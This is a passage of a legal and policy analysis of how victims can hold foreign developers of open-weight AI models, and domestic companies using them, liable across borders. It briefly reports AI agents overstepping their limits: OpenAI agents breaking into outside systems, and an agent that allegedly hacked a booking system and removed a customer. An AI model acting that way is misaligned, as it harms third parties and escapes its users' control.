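In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), a Taiwanese maker of motorcycle tyre tubes wanted Asahi, a Japanese valve maker, to share the cost of a crash in California. Asahi knew that some of its valves ended up there. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that California could not hear the claim, partly because the only remaining dispute was between two foreign companies. But four justices thought that knowing a product will end up in a state is generally enough for that state's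 courts to hear a claim against its maker, while four others also required an act aimed at the state, such as advertising there.

*J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) did not settle the matter. A British company's metal-cutting machine had severed four of Robert Nicastro's fingers in New Jersey. The company sold its machines through an American distributor, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) noted that the company had no office in New Jersey and neither advertised nor sent employees there. Six justices rejected jurisdiction, but only four of them joined an opinion requiring a company to target the state itself. The other two did not want to set a broad rule without considering companies that sell worldwide from a website.

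*Ford Motor v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) was more favourable to victims. Ford argued that courts in Montana and Minnesota could not hear claims over two crashes because it had first sold both cars in other states. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states, and the Court found this business closely enough related to the claims, even though it had not caused them.

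A developer that only posts weights on a public site has a strong defence under these cases, because anyone can download the file and the developer does nothing to direct it to any particular place. In 2002, California's Supreme Court decided a similar case against Matthew Pavlovich, a student in Indiana who had helped to post online a program that broke DVD copy protection. The court held, by four votes to three, that California courts could not hear the claim, even though Pavlovich should have known that the program might hurt the state's film industry.

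The defence is weaker if the developer also does business in the state. Suppose it sells access to the same model to companies in Montana, and a downloaded copy harms someone there. The victim could argue, as in *Ford*, that the developer serves the local market with the same product and that the origin of the particular copy doesn't matter. The developer would reply that an unknown person altered the copy and a gang ran it abroad, whereas the cars in *Ford* were still the product Ford had made. A federal appeals court also made it easier to sue online businesses in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), when it let a Californian sue a Canadian payments company that had installed tracking files on his phone, although the company treated customers in every state alike. However, a developer of downloaded weights never interacts with the victim's device, as Shopify did.

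Congress could remove much of the difficulty by passing a federal AI liability law, which could reach developers that no state can. If a claim arises under federal law and no single state has jurisdiction, a federal court can base its jurisdiction on the defendant's dealings with the whole country. Negligence claims generally arise under state law, so they do not qualify. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court also held that the constitutional limits on jurisdiction are looser for federal courts than for state courts.

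### Where harm occurs under European and British rules

European courts look mainly at where the harm happened. If the developer is based in the EU, as Mistral is in France, a victim in another member state can sue where the damage occurred or where the event that caused it took place. The EU's Court of Justice adopted this rule in 1976, after a French mine polluted the Rhine and damaged a Dutch plant nursery. For a developer from outside the EU, each member state applies its own rules, many of which are similar. Germany also allows some claims against foreigners who merely have property there.

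The place where a financial loss occurred is harder to establish. The Court of Justice has held that the location of a victim's bank account is not enough by itself to give the local courts jurisdiction. Victims in Country D could add that they received the messages and made their transfers there.

In England, claimants generally need the court's permission to sue a foreign defendant. They must show that there is a serious issue to try, that England is the proper place to try it, and that the claim has one of a list of connections with the country, such as damage suffered there. In *FS Cairo v. Brownlie* (2021), the UK Supreme Court interpreted that connection broadly, allowing a claim over a car crash in Egypt because the claimant continued to suffer its effects in England. Courts may interpret it more narrowly for financial loss without an injury.

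Courts in the EU and Britain normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, wherever the developer acted. Courts in most American states instead weigh several connections between the dispute and each jurisdiction. The choice of law can decide the case for the gang's victims, who lost only money.

Some claims depend heavily on where the developer trained its model. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on its pictures. The court had jurisdiction over Stability, a London company, but Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because it had no evidence that any training had taken place in Britain. It then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an "article" under that rule, but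 it rejected the claim because the weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over imitations of its watermark in some images from early versions of the model. It later received permission to appeal on the import question.

A foreign developer could still face some British claims despite the ruling. For example, a negligence claim over a hospital attack would depend on whether damage occurred in Britain, regardless of where the developer trained the model.

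### Delivering papers and obtaining evidence

Most large economies, including China and the United States, have joined the Hague Service Convention of 1965. Under the Convention, a claimant sends the court papers to an authority in the defendant's country, which delivers them. China requires a Chinese translation and objects to delivery by post, and the process often takes many months. A state can refuse if delivery would infringe its sovereignty or security. If the claimant has received no certificate of delivery after six months despite every reasonable effort, the court may be able to proceed without one. The claimant may not need the Convention if the developer has an American subsidiary that can accept papers for it.

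Evidence is harder to obtain. An American court can order a company before it to produce documents held abroad, but China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give foreign courts or police data stored in China without official approval. A Chinese developer could then face penalties in both countries, and an American judge might instruct the jury to assume that the missing records were unfavourable to it. This pressure only works on a developer that is taking part in the case, because one that has stayed away has little reason to fear another order.

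Foreign victims of American models have an advantage here because a US statute lets people involved in foreign lawsuits ask an American court for evidence from companies in the United States. In the hypothetical case, if the host in country B were American, victims could use the statute to request the uploader's account details. American privacy law would usually prevent the host from disclosing the contents of private messages in a civil case.

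### Turning a judgment into money

A court can rule against a developer that never appears, but country D's officials cannot seize a bank account in country A, so the victims must ask a court there to recognise the judgment. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires such recognition between its members, which include the EU and Britain but not the United States or China. Even between members, it would be little help to the gang's victims, because its main provision for accidents and other wrongs covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. The victims lost savings, and the developer trained and published the model outside country D.

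Outside the Convention, recognition depends on national law and other treaties. Chinese courts have recognised some American commercial judgments since 2017, because American courts had recognised Chinese ones. Chinese courts can refuse if a judgment violates China's sovereignty, security or public interest, and might do so on this ground if asked to enforce a large award against a leading AI company.

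Victims are more likely to collect damages if the developer has assets in their own country or in one that will recognise the judgment. These could include an office, shares in a subsidiary, or money that local customers owe. If Moonshot agreed to share revenue from Kimi K3 with American cloud companies, a creditor with an American judgment could ask a court to redirect Moonshot's share to them. A developer that publishes weights and sells nothing abroad has no such payments to redirect.

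### Ten years of litigation over Chinese drywall

American homeowners have made a reluctant Chinese manufacturer pay before. After a housing boom and the hurricanes of 2005, builders imported large quantities of Chinese drywall, the plaster panels used for interior walls. Some of it gave off sulphur gases that corroded wiring and air conditioners. One of the main manufacturers was Taishan Gypsum, part of a group under China's state-owned CNBM Group.

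| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Federal judges combined the lawsuits before Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans |
| 2010 | Taishan ignored a claim from seven Virginia families, and Fallon awarded them $2.6 million by default; Taishan then appeared and disputed jurisdiction |
| 2012 | Fallon ruled that American courts had jurisdiction over Taishan |
| 2014 | An appeals court agreed; Taishan abandoned the case, and Fallon held it in contempt and barred it from doing business in the United States |
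| 2015 | Taishan returned and paid the Virginia judgment |
| 2016 | Fallon dismissed CNBM Group because of its sovereign immunity |
| 2019 | Taishan and related companies agreed to settle most remaining claims for about $248 million |
| 2020 | Fallon approved the settlement |

Taishan had clearer connections to the United States than many AI developers do. It made more than 100,000 panels for one Virginia company and marked them with that company's name. The evidence also remained in the houses, where inspectors could find the panels on the walls.

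The contempt order probably mattered more than the original judgment. It threatened the American business of Taishan and its affiliates, so continuing to ignore the court could have cost the group far more than $2.6 million. A similar order would worry Alibaba, which sells cloud services around the world, but not an anonymous uploader or a laboratory with no foreign customers.

Knauf, a German-owned group whose Chinese factory had also made defective drywall, had a reputation and a business to protect in the West, and it agreed to a much larger settlement in 2011. The Taishan settlement took ten years of combined litigation, and thousands of homeowners shared legal costs that a single fraud victim could not have afforded.

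### Missouri's judgment and sovereign immunity

In April 2020, Missouri sued China, the Chinese Communist Party and several Chinese institutions over the Covid-19 pandemic. China refused to take part. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2022 because foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits. An appeals court revived one claim, that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because it considered the alleged hoarding a commercial activity, for which states have no immunity. In March 2025 the judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion, three times the estimated loss, because federal antitrust law triples damages.

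The award is about a hundred times larger than the Taishan settlement but much harder to collect. American law protects most of a foreign state's property even after a judgment against it, with exceptions mainly for property in commercial use. Missouri's attorney general promised to seize Chinese-owned assets, including farmland, but land owned by a private Chinese company is not the Chinese government's property. By the end of 2025 Missouri had collected nothing, and Chinese institutions had sued it in Wuhan for about $50 billion.

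These immunity rules apply to an AI developer if it counts as part of a foreign state. Under American law, a company counts if the state directly owns most of its shares. A subsidiary of a state-owned company does not count on that basis, and neither does a private developer in which a state fund holds a minority stake. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi and publishes the Falcon models, would have a better claim to immunity than DeepSeek.

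Even a state-owned developer could lose its immunity for commercial activity. American courts treat an activity as commercial if private companies do the same kind of thing, whatever the state's purpose, and private companies often publish models. If the developer published the model abroad, the victims would also have to show that the release had a direct effect in the United States. The developer would argue that the effect was indirect, because someone else had removed the safeguards and a gang had chosen to commit fraud. British law similarly gives a separate state-owned company immunity only for acts of government. A claim by one state against another instead concerns what states owe each other under international law.

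### What the EU AI Act requires of model developers

A regulator can act without an injured claimant or proof that a model caused a particular loss. The EU's AI Act covers developers based anywhere if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public hub or repository as one way of placing it on the market in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. Posting weights on Hugging Face can therefore bring a developer under EU rules even if doing so would not give a New Jersey court jurisdiction.

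According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer's duties depend on whether the model qualifies for an open-source exemption and whether it poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

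| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical records for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against hacking | No | No | Yes |

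To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use, and let anyone use, modify and share the model. Freshfields notes that a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or charges large users. But the developer may sell optional services alongside the free model. Alibaba could therefore keep the exemption for a Qwen model while earning money from its cloud, even if a court treated the same release as commercial under the EU's product liability rules.

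The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is only a third of the threshold, although V3 competed with leading American models at the time. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

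*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points out that most of the usual ways to reduce risk stop working once a model's weights are public. The Act's main value for open models is therefore that it makes developers act before publication. Someone who only removes a model's refusals would almost never take on a developer's duties, because the Act's threshold for modifiers is too high.

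The authorised representative gives regulators a contact inside the EU. Under Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the representative checks that the developer has met its obligations, keeps its technical records for ten years and provides them on request. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why. Resigning alerts the regulator but leaves it without a local contact when it needs one. The required mandate covers dealings with authorities, so victims cannot assume they can serve a lawsuit on the representative.

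### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against model developers since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists powers to demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Any fine would go to public budgets, not to victims.

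The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for developers, so it saw the process from their side. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies around the world and mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies, so it is unclear how many Chinese developers received a request or replied.

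On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, a European Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For an open model, such an order could affect only download pages and paid services in the EU. By late November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Campaigners were still urging it to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

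Chinese developers' compliance looks poor on the one duty that outsiders can easily check. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searched for the training-data summaries that even exempt open models must publish, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports finding only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The search may have missed some because summaries are hard to find. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had released newer models.

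The AI Office may lack the staff to pursue them all. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### DeepSeek in Italy and Clearview's unpaid fines

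European privacy regulators have tried to discipline foreign AI companies. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

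DeepSeek later became more cooperative. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 over inadequate warnings that the chatbot could make things up, and closed it in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025, then restored them in April after changing its privacy practices. DeepSeek had an app and users to lose in both countries. Neither country's measures stopped anyone from downloading DeepSeek's weights and running them privately.

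Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, had much less to lose. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not complied, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to about €96 million. Clearview argued that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch fine was unenforceable. The privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that the company had ignored the EU authorities.

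American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so European regulators have looked for other ways to put pressure on foreign companies. The Dutch authority said it was investigating whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could make travel to Europe risky for them. A Chinese developer with no European business could ignore an AI Act fine the way Clearview has ignored its European fines.

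### Requiring a local agent

If a foreign developer must appoint an agent in the victims' country to accept court papers, the victims can skip the months of waiting under the Hague Service Convention. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that would create product-style liability for AI, would require foreign developers to name such an agent before making an AI system available in the United States. The attorney general would keep a public register of agents. A developer without an agent could not deploy its systems in the country, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop it from doing so.

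Unlike the EU's rule, the bill has no exemption for open-source models, so it would cover the developers who are hardest to reach. But it does not define "foreign developer" or what it means to make a system available. A volunteer in Norway who posts a small model might have to find an American agent or break the law. A developer in China might ignore the requirement, and the bill does not require Hugging Face or other hosts to remove that developer's files.

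An agent would also solve only the problem of service. The bill does not state that appointing one means accepting the jurisdiction of American courts, although Congress could add this. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which companies that registered to do business in the state agreed to be sued there. Even without such a provision, the bill's federal right to sue would help with jurisdiction, since federal courts could count the developer's dealings with the whole country. Collection would remain a problem, because an agent need not hold any of the developer's money. Requiring insurance or a deposit would address this, but might drive away small developers who pose little risk.

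South Korea has a narrower rule. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative if they meet a threshold for worldwide revenue, revenue from AI services, or daily users in Korea (one million). A small company that publishes weights and earns little could fall below all three thresholds, no matter how many Koreans ran its model on their own machines. The maximum fine for not appointing a representative is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

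The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is unlikely to become law soon. The bill tracker wtfvote.us had recorded no action by June 2026 beyond the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee, and another tracker, LegiPlex, found no companion bill. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when Durbin retires.

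The bill would also let a victim hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the court has no jurisdiction over the developer or the developer is insolvent. Someone harmed by an American company's chatbot could then sue that company for a foreign developer's mistakes. A similar law would not help Country D's victims, because the deployer in their case is the gang.

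## Holding domestic companies responsible

A victim who cannot reach a foreign developer can often find a domestic company that sold, stored or used its model. That company has a local address and usually insurance, and a local court can seize its property without another country's help. It may also have made some of the decisions that led to the harm, such as giving a chatbot access to customers' accounts.

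Victims of ordinary hacking already hold domestic companies responsible. In 2017 hackers stole data about some 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source program that Equifax had failed to update although a fix was available. American prosecutors later charged four members of China's military, none of whom has stood trial. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million.

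### Companies that build a model into a product

In the earlier example, a patient takes a dangerous dose of medicine on the advice of a health app built on country A's model. The app's maker may be based in the patient's own country. Under the EU's product liability directive, the maker of a finished product is liable for defects in its components, including software it downloaded for free. A university that published the model outside any commercial activity would be exempt, but a company that sells the app would not. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on somebody else's product, so it cannot avoid liability by renaming a model.

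If the developer is liable too, it and the local company each owe the patient the full amount. The patient would naturally claim from the local company, which could then try to recover some of it from the developer. But the company would face the same cross-border obstacles as the patient, and unlike the patient, it has accepted the developer's licence, which probably excludes liability. An article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that disputes over some Chinese developers' licence terms would go to Chinese courts. The standard MIT and Apache licences, which many Chinese developers use, do not name a court.

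Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer under the directive. Modifiers can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part they did not affect. A mechanic who replaced a car's radio can point out that the brakes failed, but this defence is harder to apply to a language model because further training can change weights throughout the file. The modifier's best evidence would be a test showing that the original model makes the same mistake just as often.

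The EU's AI Act has a different test, which decides who must carry out a model developer's regulatory duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For DeepSeek's V3 model, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Further training on 100 million tokens would take about

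6 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^8 ≈ 2.2 × 10^19

operations, or roughly one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the Act's own thresholds: 10^25 operations if the original poses systemic risk and 10^23 if it does not. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and any new training data, unless the original poses systemic risk, in which case further duties apply.

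The test spares thousands of small companies from writing reports about models they barely changed. But it measures effort, and a change that takes little effort, such as removing a model's refusals, can be the most dangerous. A company that sells an app containing the modified model still has duties as the provider of an AI system, including marking its output.

### Importers and distributors

The product liability directive also gives victims a series of other companies to pursue if the manufacturer is outside the EU:

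| Situation | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| The product or a component was defective | Its manufacturer, wherever it is based |
| That manufacturer is outside the EU | Also the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU |
| There is no importer or representative in the EU | The company that stores and ships the product for the manufacturer |
| The victim cannot identify any of these companies in the EU | A distributor that fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |
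| The product came through an online marketplace that looked like the seller | The marketplace, on the same terms as a distributor |

These rules fit physical goods better than downloads. A German company that resells a foreign model unchanged is plausibly its importer. If a consumer downloads the file directly from a foreign site, there may be no importer, and nobody has warehoused or shipped it. A representative appointed under the AI Act might count as an authorised representative under these rules too, which could make firms reluctant to take the role.

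American courts disagree about when a marketplace is liable for a foreign seller's defective product. Angela Bolger bought a laptop battery on Amazon from a Hong Kong company and was severely burned when it exploded. The seller never appeared in court. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package. A year later the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon could not be liable for injuries to a toddler who swallowed the battery from a Chinese seller's remote control, because Amazon had never owned the product. A site that offers free model files does less than Amazon did in either case.

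### Hosts and their immunities

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores files for users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about. It must let anyone report such content, and it loses its protection if it learns that a file is illegal and does not act quickly. Governments in the EU cannot require these companies to check everything that users upload.

The victims in country D could therefore send the host a notice about the uploader's file. But the notice works only if the file is illegal, and in most countries removing a model's refusals is not a crime. A court could more easily find the file illegal if the uploader had advertised the model for fraud. After a valid notice, the host could also block new uploads with the same hash, but anyone could avoid this by quantizing the model, which changes the hash.

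In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. No court has settled whether this covers model weights, but it would be a strong defence for a site that only stores them. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims. Axios notes that the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove validly reported intimate images within 48 hours. The Act does not require them to remove the model that produced the images.

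A cloud company that runs the model has a weaker defense against liability. The model's text comes from the company's own computers, so the company may be unable to argue that someone else supplied it. The company can also keep logs, filter requests and close accounts, so a court can reasonably expect more of it.

### Companies that put a model to use

A deployer chooses what a model is for and what it can do. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The tribunal did not need to know who had made the software. A bank in country D whose chatbot gave customers false information about their accounts would probably be held liable for similar reasons.

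Responsibility is harder to assign when the software acts on its own. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user chose the task, but the company that built the agent decided which tools it had and whether it needed permission to use them. The legal scholar Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while hosts and deployers may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

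### The breached Korean banks

An organisation that loses its customers' data may be held responsible for its poor security even if nobody catches the hacker. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to show that its precautions were appropriate.

South Korea has a similar rule. Customers can claim up to 3 million won each (about $2,000) for leaked data without proving the size of their loss, unless the organisation shows that it was not at fault. If all of the roughly 25,000 affected Shinhan customers received the maximum, the bank would owe 75 billion won. But after a huge leak of credit card data in 2014, courts typically awarded 100,000 won per person. At that rate, Shinhan would owe 2.5 billion won, or less than $2 million.

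On 8 October 2026, about a week after the attacks came to light and sooner than any court could have acted, a committee of the National Assembly voted to summon the heads of KB Kookmin, Shinhan, Hana, Woori and NH NongHyup to an audit on 19 October. Park Sang-hyuk, a ruling-party lawmaker, said the committee would question them about their responsibility for security lapses and seek specific commitments to invest more, Lee reports. These are the country's five largest commercial banks, but Woori and NH NongHyup are not among the five known victims that Lee lists. The committee did not summon the heads of two banks that are on that list, Yegaram Savings Bank and BNK Busan Bank.

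The regulator accepted some of the blame. Lee Eog-weon, chair of the Financial Services Commission, told parliament that the government's response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". The government was considering relaxing its network separation rules, which require banks to keep internal systems apart from the internet. The rules are meant to keep attackers out, but they also limit banks' use of outside AI services to find flaws. A bank could fairly argue that it should not be liable for failing to use a defence that the regulator had restricted.

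None of this depended on identifying the attacker or the model. DeepSeek's role would matter to the banks' liability only if it affected which precautions were reasonable. Attacks made easier by AI probably call for stronger precautions, since a bank can no longer assume that few people have the skill to break in.

### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told Congress

The U.S. House committees investigated companies that had adopted Chinese models and were open enough about it to answer questions. They wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026 and to DoorDash in July. Bot Mutiny, which reviewed about 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation in those pages that any of the three companies had broken the law.

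Airbnb uses a Qwen-based assistant for guests and hosts, and a customised Qwen model to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It has said that most of its AI runs on American models and that it uses Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026). The committees accepted that hosting the models on American servers makes users' data much less likely to reach China, but this does not fix flaws in the weights.

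DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company counted 25 model families, but it included only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run, so the full number may be higher. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most others almost immediately. A company in that position might have to keep using a model for up to six months after someone finds a serious flaw in it.

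Anysphere's case is different because its customers knew the product as Composer 2 and had no reason to connect it with Moonshot. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", which makes it harder to trace than Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company.

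The committees' recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running" include a provenance standard for tracing models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The committees also want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The government has already taken a smaller step. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

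The Trump administration has also discussed a disclosure rule for private companies. Three people told Reuters that companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Such a rule would give customers and investigators a starting point, but it would work only for companies that know which models they use. It would also have to specify whether American models built on Chinese weights, such as some of NVIDIA's, count as Chinese.

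### Keeping a record of every model

Software companies already keep lists of components, called software bills of materials, so that they can find vulnerable code quickly. After researchers revealed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program, in December 2021, many organisations spent weeks finding out which of their systems used it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most digital products to keep a software bill of materials from December 2027.

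A bill of materials for a model needs more than a list of files, which does not show what went into the weights. Cisco recommends recording the base model, how it was changed, the main datasets, other models used in training, licences and anyone with access after deployment. A company that wants to use the bill of materials after an incident should also record file hashes and the products that use each model.

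| Entry | Use after an incident |
|---|---|
| Supplier, version and hash of each file | Shows exactly which model the company ran |
| Base model and how it was changed | Identifies products that may share a flaw in the base |
| Main datasets, and models that wrote or graded training text | Reveals influences that did not come through the weights |
| Licence and supply contract | Shows what the supplier promised and where to sue |
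| Anyone who can update the model or read its data | Tells investigators who else may hold logs |
| Products and settings that use the model | Tells engineers what to switch off |

The company should calculate each file's hash when the file arrives, compare it with the one the developer published, and check again before putting the model to use. A match proves that nobody altered the file after the developer published the hash, but not that the developer was honest or that the model is safe.

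Contracts can cover some of what a company cannot check for itself. A supplier can promise that its account of the model's origin is true, and agree to report any flaw it discovers and to pay for losses if it lied. A host can agree to keep logs for a fixed period. The value of these promises depends on the supplier's willingness and ability to pay, and a company that downloads free weights usually gets no promises.

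After an incident, the company should save the model file, settings, prompts and logs before replacing anything. It may then have to report the incident quickly. Under EU law, organisations generally have 72 hours to notify a data protection authority of a breach that puts people at risk. Since September 2026, makers of digital products have also had 24 hours to give a first warning of a flaw that attackers are exploiting. These reports would be more useful for attribution if they included the model's hash and the models it is known to derive from.

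### A renamed model in a medical product

Suppose a software company in an EU country buys a model called MedHelper from a local start-up and sells it to patients in an app. The start-up claims to have trained MedHelper from scratch, but it actually trained country A's model a little further and renamed it. Researchers later discover that country A's model recommends dangerous doses of a common drug.

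The software company searches its bill of materials for country A's model and finds nothing, because the start-up lied. Comparing hashes does not help either, since further training changed the file. But the company has MedHelper's weights, so it can run a lineage test, which would very probably reveal the connection because the changes were so light. It then has to test MedHelper for the flaw, because the extra training might have removed it.

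If the flaw is still there and has injured a patient, the software company is liable under the EU directive even though it believed the start-up. The directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a company's own ignorance is not enough. The patient could also pursue the start-up and, if its release was commercial, the developer in country A. The software company could sue the start-up for lying, but would recover only what the start-up could pay.

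In an American negligence case, the company's ignorance might protect it. A jury would ask whether the company had requested evidence of how the start-up trained the model, and whether the start-up's answers should have made it suspicious. As lineage tests become cheaper, it will be harder to justify skipping one for a medical product.

### Whether responsibility should follow control

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party be responsible for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for training and release; sites that distribute models, for origin information and file checks; product builders, for permissions and deployment; and users, for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify cars, drivers need a licence, and in many American states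 a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

The rule gives sensible answers to many of the cases above, since Air Canada controlled its chatbot and the Korean banks controlled most of their own security. It also explains why a host that runs a model should have more duties than one that only stores the model's files. But the rule is less helpful when someone has planted a flaw in the model. The software company in the MedHelper case controlled the decision to sell the app, but it could not have found every dangerous behaviour hidden in billions of weights.

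This would affect small companies most. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) acknowledges that American companies choose Chinese open models for their capabilities, lower cost and ease of customisation. A five-person start-up that chose one for those reasons has no safety team. If liability deters it from using open models, it will probably buy access from one of the largest AI companies. Buytaert warns that rules only the biggest laboratories can satisfy may protect those laboratories from competition.

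Duties can depend on a company's size and its product's risks. A model that sorts restaurant menus needs less careful examination than one that recommends medicine. Companies can also share the cost of testing. If 1,000 companies use the same model and each runs its own $100,000 safety test, they spend $100 million, mostly on repeating the same work. A public laboratory could test the model once, leaving each company to test only its own changes and connections. The House committees recommend systematic government evaluations of Chinese models, which could serve this purpose. An injured patient needs compensation whatever the company's size, so even a small company selling medical advice should probably have to carry insurance.

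A more fundamental objection is that a court may never review the developer's decision to publish the model. Buytaert would hold developers responsible for that decision, but a rule that a country can enforce only against domestic companies does not reach foreign developers in practice. Responsibility then falls on the domestic companies that use the model. They have to find and fix a flaw separately in every product, although the developer could have fixed it once before release.

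Holding domestic companies liable may still put some pressure on the foreign developer. Companies that expect to pay for a model's flaws will ask for test results and prefer safer models, and a developer that wants its models to be popular has a reason to provide both. The effect is probably modest when the companies pay the developer nothing, as with Airbnb and DoorDash. A domestic lawsuit can also produce evidence about the original model that regulators can later use against its developer.

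Buytaert would let governments block a model's release only if publication would make catastrophic harm much easier and a ban would meaningfully reduce the danger. The proposal expressly excludes fraud from catastrophic harm, so it would not have stopped country A's chat model. Whether a powerful hacking model met the test would depend on the same comparison with rival models used to establish causation.

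### Criminals with private copies

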